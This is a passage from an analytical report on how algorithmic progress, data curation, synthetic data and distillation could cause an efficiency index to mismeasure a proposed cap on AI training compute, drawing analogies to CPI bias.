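Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) applies the same formula to a different question: how much faster AI software could improve if researchers had unlimited labour and a fixed stock of chips. The upper limit on that speed-up rises from 2 at an elasticity of 0.5 to 4 at about 0.67, 32 at about 0.83 and 1,024 at about 0.91. A regulator would therefore need a very precise estimate of the elasticity to tell a tolerable error from an enormous one.

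Forethought gives several reasons to distrust such extrapolation. Economists usually estimate the elasticity where the ratio of the two inputs varies only about twofold, but MIRI's cap would cut a leading model's compute more than tenfold. Economists also use the formula more for mathematical convenience than because data support it. Estimates over longer periods tend to be higher, perhaps because firms need time to invent ways of producing with a new mix of inputs, which fits Samuelson's principle. Researchers also have several routes to better AI and will take whichever depends least on compute, so the easiest substitute matters more to a capped developer than the average one.

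Existing estimates for AI concern research, not the training of a single model, and they differ. *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) estimates the elasticity of substitution between compute and researchers' labour at 2.58, or at about −0.10 (effectively zero) if the relevant input is the number of experiments near the size of the largest models.

### Changing the mix and improving the inputs

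So far X has stood for any unmeasured input, and it could rise because the developer bought more of that input or because the input got better. The distinction matters for predicting the error. In the earlier example, better text doubled the developer's effective compute per FLOP. Suppose the developer contributed a factor of 1.25 by spending more on well-known filtering methods, and someone contributed the other factor of 1.6 by inventing a better filter.

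The factor of 1.25 is substitution bias, because the developer could have hired those people in the base year but chips were a better use of the money. The factor of 1.6 is quality bias, because the better filter didn't exist in the base year. A fixed-recipe index would miss quality bias even without a cap, but a cap may make it larger, because a high shadow price gives researchers a reason to work on saving compute.

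Gains from substitution may reach a limit sooner than gains from quality improvements. In the $20 million example, moving money into data was worth 1.9 times as much compute when the cap was 1 unit. If the regulator lowers the cap to a third of a unit, the shadow price rises from $19 million to $59 million, but the multiple rises only to 1.97. The developer has already moved nearly all its money into data and can't exceed a factor of 2 without a bigger budget, while improvements in the data face no such limit. This resembles the Boskin Commission's finding that quality accounted for more of the CPI's bias than substitution did, although one made-up example can't show that the proportions would be similar.

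Multiplying separately measured gains can overstate their combined effect. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) measured how much compute each of several well-known improvements saved in small Transformers, the design behind today's language models, and small LSTMs, the design that Transformers replaced. Multiplied together, the individual gains came to 21.7-fold. When the researchers combined the improvements in one model, the actual gain was 7.9-fold, because some of them overlapped. A regulator who measured a dozen overlooked improvements one by one and multiplied the results could easily overcorrect and set the cap too low.

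### The CPI's biases and their counterparts

Each kind of bias that the Boskin Commission described has a rough equivalent under a compute cap.

| Bias in the CPI | Example from shopping | Counterpart under a cap |
|---|---|---|
| Upper-level substitution | Chicken instead of beef | Paying experts to write training examples instead of buying compute |
| Lower-level substitution | One kind of apple instead of another | A smaller model trained on more text for the same FLOP |
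| New outlets | The same video recorder from a superstore | Computation that the cap does not count, such as inference after release |
| Better quality | A car that lasts longer | Cleaner text of the same kind and amount |
| New products | The cellular phone | A training method that did not exist in the base year |

The Commission warned that its categories overlapped. It also described cases where a new product replaces something in a different part of the index, as when a drug makes surgery unnecessary or people read news on a screen instead of buying a newspaper. Because the CPI kept these goods in separate groups, it could not fully record the saving. An efficiency index with separate entries for data, model size and post-training could also undercount savings if, for example, reinforcement learning replaced some pretraining.

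The analogy is weakest on prices. Statisticians can correct much of the CPI's substitution bias with a Fisher or Törnqvist index because they know what goods cost and how much people spend on them. Under a cap, the only observed price is the rental price of chips, which can be far below the shadow price of FLOP. In the $20 million example, compute falls from 50% of the developer's recorded spending before the cap to 5% after it. A Törnqvist index of inputs based on market prices averages these shares and gives compute a weight of 27.5%. The right weight is 50%, because at the shadow price compute still accounts for $19 million out of $38 million.

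Relative prices in shops move both up and down, whereas a cap that falls each year pushes the shadow price of compute in one direction. A household also has little influence on the CPI, while developers as a group partly determine the efficiency index. If they improve the architecture, the index rises and the regulator cancels the gain by lowering the cap, but they keep any gain from improving the data. Even an honest developer therefore has reason to prefer work that the index doesn't track.

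### When the error reverses

A fixed-recipe index can also lead a regulator to lower the cap too far when new methods save a lot of compute in large training runs but little in small ones. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) describes this difference using a straight line that relates capability to the logarithm of training compute. Progress might raise the whole line, so every developer gains equally, or steepen it, so developers with more compute gain more. The paper's main estimate of progress assumes that the line rises without steepening.

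Experiments by Gundlach and colleagues suggest that some of the most important advances did make it steeper. They trained Transformers and LSTMs of increasing size and compared the compute each needed to predict text equally well. The Transformer needed 7.9 times less compute at an easy target and 29 times less at a harder one. They estimated a total gain of about 3,360-fold over the LSTM after extrapolating to 2023 compute budgets and adding the other improvements they studied. For a tiny run of 10¹⁶ FLOP, the total gain was perhaps 20-fold.

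The switch to Transformers and a later correction that gave models more training text for their size together account for 88% of the larger figure on a logarithmic scale. The exact numbers are uncertain because the largest Transformer in these experiments had 29 million parameters, and the estimate for 2023 extrapolates the trends over about six powers of ten. But the two changes still explained most of the gain when the researchers varied the difference between the two trends by 25% either way.

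Suppose training runs are capped at 10²⁴ FLOP, and a new method triples efficiency in runs of 10²⁶ FLOP but improves it only 1.5-fold at the cap. A regulator who relies on results from the larger runs sets the index at 3 and lowers the cap to 3.3 × 10²³ FLOP. Developers then get 5 × 10²³ FLOP of effective compute, half of what the regulator intended. A regulator who extrapolates from models much smaller than the cap allows would instead underestimate the gain.

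*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) considers an extreme version, in which better algorithms raise capability only as long as developers have enough training compute to use them. Past that point, further algorithmic progress does not help a developer at the cap. If the regulator still counted that progress, each cut to the cap would reduce capability.

The choice of base recipe can have a similar effect. Gundlach and colleagues assume that developers train a series of mixture-of-experts models (Transformers that use only part of the network for each token), each with more compute than the last. Efficiency grows by about 63% a year when measured against LSTMs, but it doesn't grow when measured against ordinary Transformers, because the newer models are always twice as efficient as these. The apparent progress over LSTMs comes from the increase in training compute, because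 LSTMs fall further behind as training runs get larger.

A cap would stop budgets from growing, and much of that measured progress would stop too. Gundlach and colleagues add that limits on compute could also delay the discovery of methods whose advantages appear only in large runs. A regulator who lowered the limit at the rate of progress measured before the cap could therefore lower it too fast. But they didn't test improvements in data or reinforcement learning in their experiments, so developers might still be making gains in those areas that the index doesn't count. The two errors could partly cancel out, but a regulator couldn't assume that they would.

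The error can also reverse when developers lose access to something in the base recipe. Statistical offices had this problem in 2020, when lockdowns closed restaurants and gyms that were still in the CPI's basket. International agencies advised them to carry forward the last known prices, adjusted for inflation. Diewert and Fox (2020), in *Measuring Real Consumption and CPI Bias under Lockdown Conditions*, showed that this method made the index understate the rise in the cost of living.

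Their argument uses the reservation price, which is the price just high enough that a household would choose to buy none of a good. A person who can't go to a restaurant at any price is in the same position as one who finds the price just too high, so the reservation price belongs in the index. It is usually well above the last price charged. In the simplest case, with one good available and one missing, carrying the old price forward is correct only if the two are perfect substitutes.

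A developer might similarly lose a collection of text when a licence expires or a court rules against using it. A base recipe might also rely on text generated by a model too large for anyone to train under the cap. If the regulator keeps an archived copy and continues testing the old recipe, it may find that reaching the target takes 3.3 × 10²³ FLOP, while developers without the text need 5 × 10²³. The index then shows a threefold gain when the true gain is twofold, so the cap is a third too low. The loss would be harmless only if developers could find equally good text.

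## Data curation

In earlier examples, a capped developer got more out of each FLOP by training on better text. Developers produce such text through curation, which turns raw material, mostly web pages, into a training set. Filtering removes text that looks useless, such as spam, and deduplication removes repeated copies. Developers also choose the order of the training data and its mixture, meaning how much comes from web pages, books, computer code and other sources.

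SK Telecom, a South Korean phone company, curated its data under a fixed compute budget of 512 Nvidia B200 chips for about 70 days. Its *A.X K2 Technical Report* (2026) describes a pool of 16.2 trillion tokens of candidate text, far more than the company could train on within that budget. It tightened its filters and trained on 8.2 trillion. A small classifier scored documents for educational value and difficulty, and the hardest and most valuable text came late in training. The model uses 33 billion parameters for each token, so pretraining took roughly 1.6 × 10²⁴ FLOP, not far above MIRI's proposed cap. It beat the company's previous model by more than 30 percentage points on some benchmarks, although that model had trained on about 10 trillion tokens. SK Telecom also changed the architecture and added new machine-generated text, so the improvement isn't due to curation alone.

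### What better text is worth in compute

The best-known scaling law, which researchers call the Chinchilla law, predicts pretraining loss from the size of the model and the amount of text:

L = E + A/Nᵃ + B/Dᵇ

L is the loss, N the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens. The second term shrinks as N grows, the third shrinks as D grows, and E is the loss that would remain however large both became. *Scaling Laws Revisited* (Subramanyam, Chen and Grossman, 2025) gives one set of constants: E = 1.69, A = 406.4, B = 410.7, a = 0.34 and b = 0.28.

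Suppose curation makes each token as useful as m ordinary ones. The model then learns as if it had seen mD tokens, and the loss becomes

L = E + A/Nᵃ + B/(mD)ᵇ

The run still processes only D tokens, so it uses 6ND FLOP. To reach the same loss with ordinary text, the developer would have to train the same model on mD tokens, taking 6NmD FLOP. Curation is therefore exactly equivalent to an m-fold increase in training compute. This holds for any values of the constants and for any split of the budget between model size and text.

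The table works through the case of m = 3 for a model with 40 billion parameters and a cap of 10²⁴ FLOP.

| Run | Tokens processed | Equivalent in ordinary tokens | FLOP | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary text, at the cap | 4.17 trillion | 4.17 trillion | 10²⁴ | 1.911 |
| Curated text, at the cap | 4.17 trillion | 12.5 trillion | 10²⁴ | 1.879 |
| Ordinary text, three times the cap | 12.5 trillion | 12.5 trillion | 3 × 10²⁴ | 1.879 |
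| Curated text, a third of the cap | 1.39 trillion | 4.17 trillion | 3.3 × 10²³ | 1.911 |

The losses differ little because E makes up most of each one. An index that kept the base-year text would stay at 1, even though the cap would have to be 3.3 × 10²³ FLOP to hold the loss at 1.911.

Subramanyam and colleagues tested whether quality enters the law in this way. They damaged up to half of the samples in a collection of web text by replacing half the tokens in each damaged sample with random ones. They then trained small language models on three amounts of this text, from 100 million to 10 billion tokens. Their fitted formula implies that repairing a collection in which half the samples are damaged makes each token worth about twice as much. For a similar experiment in translation, it implies a factor of about 1.6. The same formula fitted all three amounts of text, which suggests that m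 doesn't depend on D. But they used only one model size for each task, so they couldn't test whether m depends on N. Random damage is also much simpler than the faults of real web pages.

### Measured gains

A fixed-recipe index changes the training method and keeps the text the same. In *DataComp-LM*, Li, Fang and colleagues (2024) did the reverse. They fixed the training recipe at each scale and varied only the text, which they drew from 240 trillion tokens of Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages. They ran 416 experiments on models with 412 million to 6.9 billion parameters, using 53 test tasks.

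The best filter was a simple classifier trained to use words and pairs of words to pick out pages resembling answers to instructions or popular explanations on Reddit. In models with 1.4 billion parameters, it raised the average score on 22 core tasks from 27.5 to 30.2, on a scale where 0 is guessing and 100 is perfect. Training the classifier to look for pages like Wikipedia instead reduced larger models' scores from 41.0 to 35.7. Adding Wikipedia, books and code to the training set raised the score when the web text was poorly filtered but lowered it when the web text was well filtered. People's judgements of quality were of little use in finding good training text, so an inspector probably couldn't assess a training set by reading samples of it.

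A 7-billion-parameter model trained on the finished dataset, plus some code and mathematics, scored 64% on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering dozens of subjects. Meta's Llama 3 8B scored 66% with 6.6 times as much compute. This ratio is only a rough guide to m, because Llama 3 scored slightly higher and the models differed in more than their training text. Later filters have improved on this dataset. *FLUX* (2026) matched the dataset's results with 34.4% less compute, a further gain of about 1.5-fold, in a small test on 39 billion tokens.

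*Pretraining progress is mostly data* compares the gains from better text with those from better training recipes. It paired public recipes from 2019 to 2025 with public text collections from the same years, in runs of up to 10¹⁹ FLOP. The newest text was 12 times as efficient as the oldest, and the newest recipe 3.7 times as efficient. Together they raised efficiency 1.57-fold a year, or about 15-fold over six years, much less than the 44-fold from multiplying the separate gains. An index that tracked only recipes would have reached about 3.7 instead of about 15, leaving a cap adjusted by it about four times too high.

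These runs were a hundred thousand times smaller than MIRI's cap would allow, and the tests were fairly easy. Many recipe improvements also help keep very large runs stable, a benefit that small experiments can't detect. Still, people who study AI progress increasingly take the importance of data seriously. Beren Millidge argued in *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress* (2025) that better data had mattered far more than most recent algorithmic improvements and that analyses based on FLOP miss this. In *The least understood driver of AI progress*, Epoch AI finds the case plausible but isn't convinced by the numbers. Some studies that tried to exclude models trained on machine-generated text still found very rapid progress.

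### General and narrow gains

The most detailed measurements come from *Language Models Improve When Pretraining Data Matches Target Tasks* (2025), which covers more than 500 models trained with between 10¹⁹ and 10²² FLOP. It compares benchmark scores instead of training loss, because easy text produces a low loss whether or not the model learns much from it. Its method ranks web pages by similarity to benchmark questions and keeps the top tenth. Models trained on these pages needed 4.7 times less compute to reach the same average score as models trained on lightly filtered text, and 1.8 to 2.8 times less than models trained on text selected by strong existing filters, including the one from DataComp-LM.

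The averages hide large differences between tasks. The gain over light filtering was 10.4-fold on ARC-Easy, a set of school science questions, but only 1.8-fold on Winogrande, which tests whether a model can work out what a pronoun refers to. So even at one scale, m depends on which tasks the regulator uses to measure it.

Some of the gain was also limited to the benchmarks used to select the text. The researchers chose text that resembled practice questions from ten standard benchmarks, without using the test questions. The resulting model averaged 66.5 on those ten, compared with 64.8 for a model trained on text from the DataComp-LM filter. On 39 other benchmarks, it scored 44.2 and the DataComp-LM model scored 46.3. The gain was even narrower when the text was chosen for a single benchmark. A model trained on text resembling Lambada, a test of predicting the last word of a passage, scored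 75.5 on that test but 26.2 on MMLU, where guessing would score about 25.

When the researchers selected text for the 39 benchmarks instead, the model scored 65.0 on the original ten, slightly better than with the DataComp-LM filter. Selecting for a wide range of tasks therefore seems to produce skills that carry over to others. A regulator could use the same test to distinguish narrow gains from general ones, by checking how much compute a curation method saves on tasks that played no part in choosing the text. Otherwise it might confuse the two and lower the cap too far. But a narrow gain could still be dangerous, because a developer might select text that makes a model better at breaking into computers while its average score on general tests falls.

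### Whether the gain depends on scale

The m-fold equivalence assumes a constant m, but filtering reduces the amount of text available. A developer that runs out of filtered text has to repeat it, and the model learns less each time. *Prescriptive Scaling Laws for Data Constrained Training* (2026) describes a version of the scaling law in which the effective amount of data approaches a ceiling as the same text is repeated.

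In *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering*, Mohri, Duchi and Hashimoto (2026) studied filtering when compute is plentiful and text is scarce. They randomly sampled 670 million tokens from Common Crawl and made five filtered versions. The loosest filter kept about half the text, and the strictest, the full DataComp-LM filter, kept 2.1%. They trained models of several sizes on each version, often repeating the text many times.

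The unfiltered text gave the worst results with little compute but the best with enough. Models with at least 330 million parameters eventually did better on unfiltered text than on any of the five filtered versions. A model with 15 million parameters showed no sign of doing so for four of them. Larger models even benefited from extra documents whose words the researchers had shuffled into random order. Mohri and colleagues suggest that a large model, unlike a small one, has room to handle bad text without disturbing what it learns from good text.

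They then estimated that the whole 240-trillion-token collection would need about 10³⁰ FLOP of compute to beat RefinedWeb, a filter that keeps 13% of the text. That is roughly 2,000 times their figure for the largest pretraining runs and a million times MIRI's cap. The estimate extrapolates far from the experiments, which used models with at most 7 billion parameters and samples of at most 10 billion tokens. All the models were dense, meaning they use every parameter for every token, whereas A.X K2 and many other recent models use a mixture of experts. The experiments also left out post-training, machine-generated text and any deliberate ordering of the data.

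Mohri and colleagues expect filtering to remain important when compute is scarce, as it would be under a cap. The capped run in the table needs 4.17 trillion tokens, and the DataComp-LM filter leaves 3.8 trillion, so a capped developer could fill almost the entire run with very strictly filtered text and repeat hardly any of it. A developer training on 15 trillion tokens couldn't. Su, Kong and colleagues (2025), in *Nemotron-CC*, therefore looked for ways to avoid the 90% loss of text that strict filters cause. Mohri and colleagues also cite *Datasets, Documents, and Repetitions* (2025) for evidence that repeating good text can be better than adding worse text when compute is limited.

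Researchers disagree about how quickly the best filter changes with compute below 10³⁰ FLOP. In *Language Models Improve When Pretraining Data Matches Target Tasks*, the best share of text to keep rose from 3% at 10²⁰ FLOP to 30% at 10²³. Extending the fitted curve to 10²⁴ gives about 40%, and each threefold cut in the cap would lower the best share by about a quarter. *Removing Noise, not Finding Gold* (2025) found no clear trend in similar experiments and suggests that the other result may come from extrapolation. If the trend is real, a falling cap would lead developers to filter more strictly each year, using methods that already existed in the base year.

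The scale at which a regulator measures curation could therefore matter a lot. Suppose curation is worth a factor of 3 in runs of 10²⁴ FLOP but only 1.2 in runs of 10²⁶. A regulator that relied on results from the largest models built before the cap would correct its index by 1.2 and leave the cap 2.5 times too high. A regulator that relied on tiny runs might set the cap too low. Small experiments are good for finding out which dataset is better. Li and colleagues found a correlation of 0.96 between results at 1.4 billion and 6.9 billion parameters. But small experiments don't show how large the advantage will be in a bigger run. The benefit of curation as a whole also probably falls more slowly with scale than the benefit of any one filter, since developers with more compute can loosen the filter and still choose the mixture and order of the data.

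### Labour and computing costs

A FLOP count leaves out the work of people who find, write and check training data. Epoch AI notes that Surge AI, which supplies such data, had revenue of more than $1 billion, and that OpenAI and Anthropic spend billions on data-related costs. Part of that spending is on reinforcement-learning tasks rather than pretraining text, but all of it would remain legal under a compute cap.

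Curation also uses some compute. *Deep Ignorance* (2025), a study that filtered pretraining text to build safeguards into a model, reports that its most thorough filtering used less than 1% of training compute. *Spend 80% of Your LLM Compute on Data, Not Training* describes a larger project that used about 6,000 H100-hours to score and filter 15 trillion tokens. Including all experiments, the project used about 80,000 hours, or 1.6% of the compute for a training run of 5 million chip-hours.

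The compute used for curation would be larger relative to a capped run. By MIRI's figures, a run of 10²⁴ FLOP takes about 280,000 hours of H100 time. Filtering on the same scale would take about 2% as much time, and the whole project about 29%. However, a developer could spread this compute over many runs or use a dataset that someone else had already filtered.

Much of this computation might not count towards a cap. Running a finished classifier over text falls outside the draft treaty's definition of a training run, and the EU's exemption for exploratory research might cover many experiments with filters. Counting the filtering would add only about 2% to a capped developer's FLOP total, but filtering made each token about eight times as useful, according to the larger project.

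## Synthetic data and distillation

Filtering can only select from existing text, but a developer can also use a model to write new training text. This moves some of the work of training into an earlier computation that a cap may not count.

The simplest way to make synthetic data is to have a model rewrite a web page, perhaps as an encyclopaedia article, a set of questions and answers, or a worked maths problem. Most of the facts in the new text come from the page. A model can also invent new problems, and the developer keeps those whose answers pass a check, such as whether the code runs correctly. In distillation, a student model learns from a teacher, usually a stronger model. The student can train on text the teacher wrote, or learn to match the probability the teacher gives to every possible next token. The probabilities contain more information than the text because they also show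 which other tokens would have fitted.

### Compute spent before training

Training a model with 8 billion parameters on 1 trillion tokens takes 6 × 8 billion × 1 trillion, or 4.8 × 10²² FLOP. Suppose a model with 70 billion parameters generated 300 billion of those tokens. Running a model takes about two operations per parameter per token, so generating the text took 2 × 70 billion × 300 billion, or 4.2 × 10²² FLOP. Counting only the training compute would leave out 47% of the total.

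If the larger model rephrased existing pages, it also had to read them. *Rewriting Scaling Laws for Synthetic Data with Compute and Data Constraints* (Roberts, Ahmed and colleagues, 2026) therefore counts four operations per parameter for each rewritten token, two for reading and two for writing. In the example, this doubles the compute used for generation to 8.4 × 10²² FLOP, well above the compute used for training.

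The compute needed to generate synthetic data depends heavily on the size of the generator. In the earlier example, a 40-billion-parameter model trains on 4.17 trillion tokens at MIRI's cap. Rephrasing 30% of its text with a 70-billion-parameter model would add 35% to the compute. Using a 1.7-billion-parameter model instead would add less than 1%.

Chip time can differ even more than FLOP. *How Can We Synthesize High-Quality Pretraining Data?* (Niklaus, Yamaguchi and colleagues, 2026) reports using a 1.7-billion-parameter model to write 486 billion tokens in about 14,700 hours of H100 time. An earlier project, REWIRE, needed about 352,000 hours to write 400 billion tokens with a 70-billion-parameter model. That is more than the 280,000 hours MIRI estimates for an entire run at its cap, although by the formula above REWIRE's tokens account for only about 11% of the cap's FLOP. One likely reason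 is that a chip generating text often waits for data from memory, so a FLOP count can understate how much hardware the work occupies.

Among the rules compared earlier, only the EU's explicitly count the compute used to generate synthetic data, and they exempt public data. In *The Economics of AI Training Data*, Oderinwale and Kazlauskas (2026) note that firms can partly replace data with compute by generating text, but that nobody has established the elasticities of substitution.

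### What rephrased text is worth

Kang, Ardalani and colleagues (2025) trained more than 1,000 models for *Demystifying Synthetic Data in LLM Pre-training*, with up to 3 billion parameters and 200 billion tokens. They mixed unfiltered web text with text that a 7-billion-parameter model had rephrased or written in the style of a textbook. With large amounts of data, a mixture of one-third rephrased and two-thirds natural text reached the same loss 5 to 10 times faster than natural text alone. Rephrased text alone was no faster than natural text, and textbook-style text alone was clearly worse. The best share of rephrased text settled at around 30%.

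Those speed-ups leave out the compute used to generate the synthetic text. Rephrasing a third of the text with a 7-billion-parameter model takes more compute than training a 1-billion-parameter student on all of it, and raises total compute about 2.6-fold. The speed-up then shrinks to between twofold and fourfold. For a 40-billion-parameter student, generation would add only about 4% to compute, but Kang and colleagues found signs that synthetic text helps larger models less.

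Roberts and colleagues counted the compute used for rephrasing when they searched for the best mixture of natural and rephrased text. They used web pages selected for educational value, a 1.7-billion-parameter rewriter, and eleven mixtures ranging from no rephrased text to only rephrased text. The best share of rephrased text rose from under 10% in runs of 3 × 10¹⁸ FLOP to 32% at 10²² FLOP, because the compute needed for rewriting grows more slowly than the compute needed to train a larger model. At 10²² FLOP, the best mixture reached an average loss of 0.983 bits per byte of text, against 1.061 for natural text alone.

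Under the main fit, a model trained only on natural text would need five times as many tokens to catch up. An alternative fit gives twelve times, with a plausible range of 6 to 45. Because the best model size grows with the number of tokens, the fivefold increase under the main fit means about 32 times the compute.

There are good reasons to discount that figure. About a third of the improvement in the average came from one of the sixteen test sources, a collection of code, where the loss fell from 1.106 to 0.694. On one set of Wikipedia text, it fell only from 0.726 to 0.716. The rewriter had seen much more code than the educational web pages contained, so a developer might have closed part of the gap by adding ordinary code. Rephrasing also helped less on text selected by the DataComp-LM filter, so some of its benefit overlaps with that of curation.

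The gain may also depend on scale differently from the gain from filtering. In the earlier formula for curated text, better text acts like more text. Roberts and colleagues instead assume that rephrased text lowers E, the loss that would remain with an unlimited model and unlimited data. On that assumption, the compute-equivalent gain grows with scale until no amount of compute spent on natural text can match the mixture. Their two fits place this point at 3.6 × 10²⁶ and 1.75 × 10²⁴ FLOP, both far beyond the largest run. A regulator's correction to the index would still depend on the level of capability chosen as the target, and for a demanding enough target there would be no finite correction.

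A larger generator doesn't necessarily produce better training text. Niklaus and colleagues compared generators with between 270 million and 27 billion parameters. Student models with 6.2 billion parameters scored 14.39 on average when trained on text from the smallest generator, 16.85 with a 1-billion-parameter generator, and 16.69 with the largest. Kang and colleagues found that gains continued up to a larger size. Their 8-billion-parameter generator beat one with 3 billion, but one with 70 billion brought no further improvement. The two teams used different prompts and tests, which may explain the disagreement.

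Variety seems to matter more than correctness in synthetic data. Niklaus and colleagues asked two models of similar size for mathematical problems. One produced a complete solution every time and the other only 68% of the time, but the less reliable model produced better training data. In a larger sample, 7,619 of the reliable model's 10,000 outputs began with the same word, so student models trained on much the same thing each time.

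Some of the gain is also limited to certain tests. Rewriting pages as tables raised scores on one reading-comprehension test by almost 19 points but lowered them on a test of everyday common sense. Niklaus and colleagues warn that a synthetic format may simply resemble a benchmark's format.

These results weaken the case for relying on a FLOP count that includes synthetic data generation. Such a count would detect a developer's use of a 70-billion-parameter rewriter, but a developer that used a small rewriter would add very little to its total and might gain as much.

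Rephrasing also helps when text is scarce. Kim, Kotha and colleagues (2026), in *Data-efficient pre-training by scaling synthetic megadocs*, trained 300-million-parameter models on only 200 million tokens of web text, repeating it as many times as helped. Adding 32 rephrased versions of each document improved the models as much as having 1.48 times as much real text, and further versions seemed unlikely to help. Splitting each document into pieces and inserting explanations of how one piece leads to the next raised the figure to 1.80. A developer at MIRI's cap has enough general text, so this benefit would matter mainly in specialised subjects.

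### Checked answers and cheap feedback

Developers can generate many answers and use an automatic check to discard the bad ones. *Statistical Analysis of Synthetic Data with Verification* (2026) cites experiments in which answers that passed such a check made much better training data than unchecked ones, and sometimes better data than the full human-written set. But a check can be too narrow. According to *When Sample Selection Bias Precipitates Model Collapse* (2026), choosing synthetic samples by their resemblance to a small local dataset removes the variety that later models need.

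Many tasks have no automatic check, so developers use preferences, which are judgements about which of two answers is better. Banerjee, Mendes and colleagues (2026) compared what the same amount of money buys from people and from models in *Human or Synthetic?*. They post-trained three open models with 7 to 8 billion parameters to be helpful in conversation and to summarise posts. An 8-billion-parameter model wrote the synthetic answers and a 32-billion-parameter model judged them. Each synthetic example cost one or two cents, against an estimated $1.30 for a human one.

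Most of the improvement from synthetic data came from the first few hundred dollars of spending. After that, results levelled off or got slightly worse. Human data did no better at any matched budget. At $13,000, human data overtook the best synthetic result on helpfulness for two of the three models, but it never caught up on summarising. For one model, synthetic data reached a 72% win rate against reference summaries, while $13,000 of human data reached 59%. Banerjee and colleagues suspect that using a single small generator limited the gains, because each extra example added less that was new.

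This pattern suggests that this input causes little substitution bias. Developers can easily afford a few hundred dollars, so they would probably have bought all the useful examples before a cap, and a higher shadow price of compute would give them no reason to buy more. Further gains would have to come from better generators or judges, which would be quality bias. However, the experiments cover only two tasks, and another AI model judged the results.

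### When distillation saves compute

*Distillation Scaling Laws* (2025) provides the most systematic evidence on distillation in pretraining. Busbridge, Shidani and colleagues trained students and teachers with between 143 million and 12.6 billion parameters, on up to 512 billion tokens. The students learned to match the teacher's probabilities. The teacher's size and the amount of text it had trained on affected the students' loss only through how well the teacher predicted text.

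If a suitable teacher already exists, distillation produces a better student than ordinary training up to a certain amount of compute, after which ordinary training catches up. That amount is higher for larger students. If the developer has to train a teacher for only one student, and the teacher's training compute is counted, ordinary training gives the better result at every compute budget. Distillation therefore saves compute only when the teacher has already been trained or has other uses. Under a cap on each training run, the saving would not be counted in either case.

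A stronger teacher can also produce a worse student. Beyond some point, the student can no longer imitate the teacher well enough to benefit from its better predictions, which Busbridge and colleagues call the capacity gap. A developer therefore can't simply choose the strongest teacher available. Some students also outperformed their teachers, so a regulator can't treat the teacher's ability as an upper limit on the student's.

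### Charging for a shared teacher

The compute attributed to a distilled model depends on how much of its teacher's computation is counted. Suppose a 70-billion-parameter teacher took 10²⁴ FLOP to train, and an 8-billion-parameter student is trained to match its probabilities over 1 trillion tokens. The first four rows of the table follow the cases Busbridge and colleagues consider. The last row divides the teacher's training compute among 20 students.

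| Computation charged to the student | Total FLOP |
|---|---|
| Training the student | 4.8 × 10²² |
| Training the student and running the teacher | 1.9 × 10²³ |
| Training the student and the teacher, with free use of stored teacher outputs | 1.05 × 10²⁴ |
| Training both and running the teacher | 1.19 × 10²⁴ |
| The same, with the teacher's training divided among 20 students | 2.4 × 10²³ |

The student is equally capable in every row, but the highest total is about 25 times the lowest. Counting everything toward the student's total would put it over MIRI's cap, even though each of the two training runs would be legal on its own.

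Dividing the teacher's training compute among its students makes less sense for a limit on capability than for a company working out what each product costs. A developer could halve the teacher compute counted toward each student by training twice as many students, without making any of them less capable. The developer also wouldn't know the final number of students when it applied for permission to train the first.

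A regulator can reasonably leave out the teacher's training if anyone can download the teacher, because using it again requires no new training. But the regulator's index still has to account for the teacher. The base-year measurement already includes the teacher's benefit if the base-year recipe used an equally good one. If that recipe used only natural text, the teacher is an unmeasured input and the cap will be too high.

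A developer can benefit from a teacher model without deliberately distilling it. Roberts and colleagues left out web pages from 2023 or later to reduce model-written text in their natural data. A developer that collects newer pages may get text written by models trained with far more compute than the cap allows, without running those models.

### Model collapse

In 2024, Shumailov and colleagues described model collapse, in which models can get worse as each generation trains on text from the one before. Suppose a fact appears in one document in 1,000, and each new model trains on only 1,000 documents written by its predecessor. Even if every model reproduced the frequencies perfectly, there would be a 37% chance that the fact was missing from the first batch. If it was missing, no later model could recover it. Rare facts and unusual styles disappear first. *Reviewing Model Collapse and Countermeasures*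 (2026) describes how errors from imperfect training also build up.

The main reply is that developers can keep the original text and add synthetic documents to it, so the rare fact remains available to every generation of models. *Screening Collapse under Recursive Synthetic Data* (2026) cites several studies in which replacing real data with synthetic data led to sharply different results from accumulating both, although accumulation prevents collapse only under certain mathematical conditions.

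Experiments with a single generation also give mixed results. Kang and colleagues found no sign of collapse with rephrased text, but textbook-style text raised the loss much as the theory predicted. Niklaus and colleagues found that adding natural text improved results for all four of their new formats. Models trained only on rewritten tutorials scored 12.32, while those also trained on web pages scored 14.30. The risk of collapse therefore seems to give developers a reason to limit the share of synthetic text, but it probably wouldn't stop them from using it under a cap.

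### When no stronger teacher can be built

A cap would also apply to future teacher models, so the strongest teachers available would be models trained before it took effect, such as DeepSeek-R1, which used about four times the compute MIRI would allow. Their benefit may decline over time, depending partly on whether the regulator changes the cap.

If the cap stays at 10²⁴ FLOP and efficiency triples each year, as Scher and colleagues assume, new models would catch up with a teacher that has four times their effective compute in about 15 months. The teacher would then be of little use. If the regulator lowers the cap in line with a correct index, new models' effective compute stays constant and the old teacher keeps its fourfold lead. It can remain useful, but there is no reason to expect the benefit to grow. An old teacher's training data also doesn't cover later events, and governments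 might restrict access to the model, though text it had already generated could remain in use.

Some evidence suggests that gains would fade without better teachers. In *Human or Synthetic?*, synthetic preference data stopped helping when the generator stayed the same. *SynthSentry* (2026) cites studies in which models' self-improvement was limited or reversed. In *TESSERA v2* (2026), a study of satellite-image models, increasing the teacher from 500 million to 2 billion parameters raised the student's overall score from 0.563 to 0.593.

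Language-model pretraining seems to depend less on strong teachers. *Scaling Properties of Same-Family On-Policy Distillation* (2026) cites work by Lu and Liu in which small or undertrained teachers improved larger students, while stronger teachers either added nothing further or reversed the gain. The small rewriter that Roberts and colleagues used took about 1.1 × 10²³ FLOP to train, so a developer could train a similar one well within MIRI's original cap.

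Roberts and colleagues also tested rephrasing without a stronger rewriter. They trained rewriters with 550 million to 3 billion parameters on 5 billion tokens of web text, and used 4,000 examples from a much stronger model to teach them to rephrase. Each rewriter then produced new versions of its own training text for a student of the same size. At every size, the best mixture gave a lower loss than the best run on the original text alone.

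Much of that benefit may have come from avoiding repetition, because the students had so little natural text that they would otherwise have trained on it many times. A compute-capped developer with trillions of tokens would have less to gain. On question-answering tests, the smallest students did best with no rephrased text at seven of the eight budgets.

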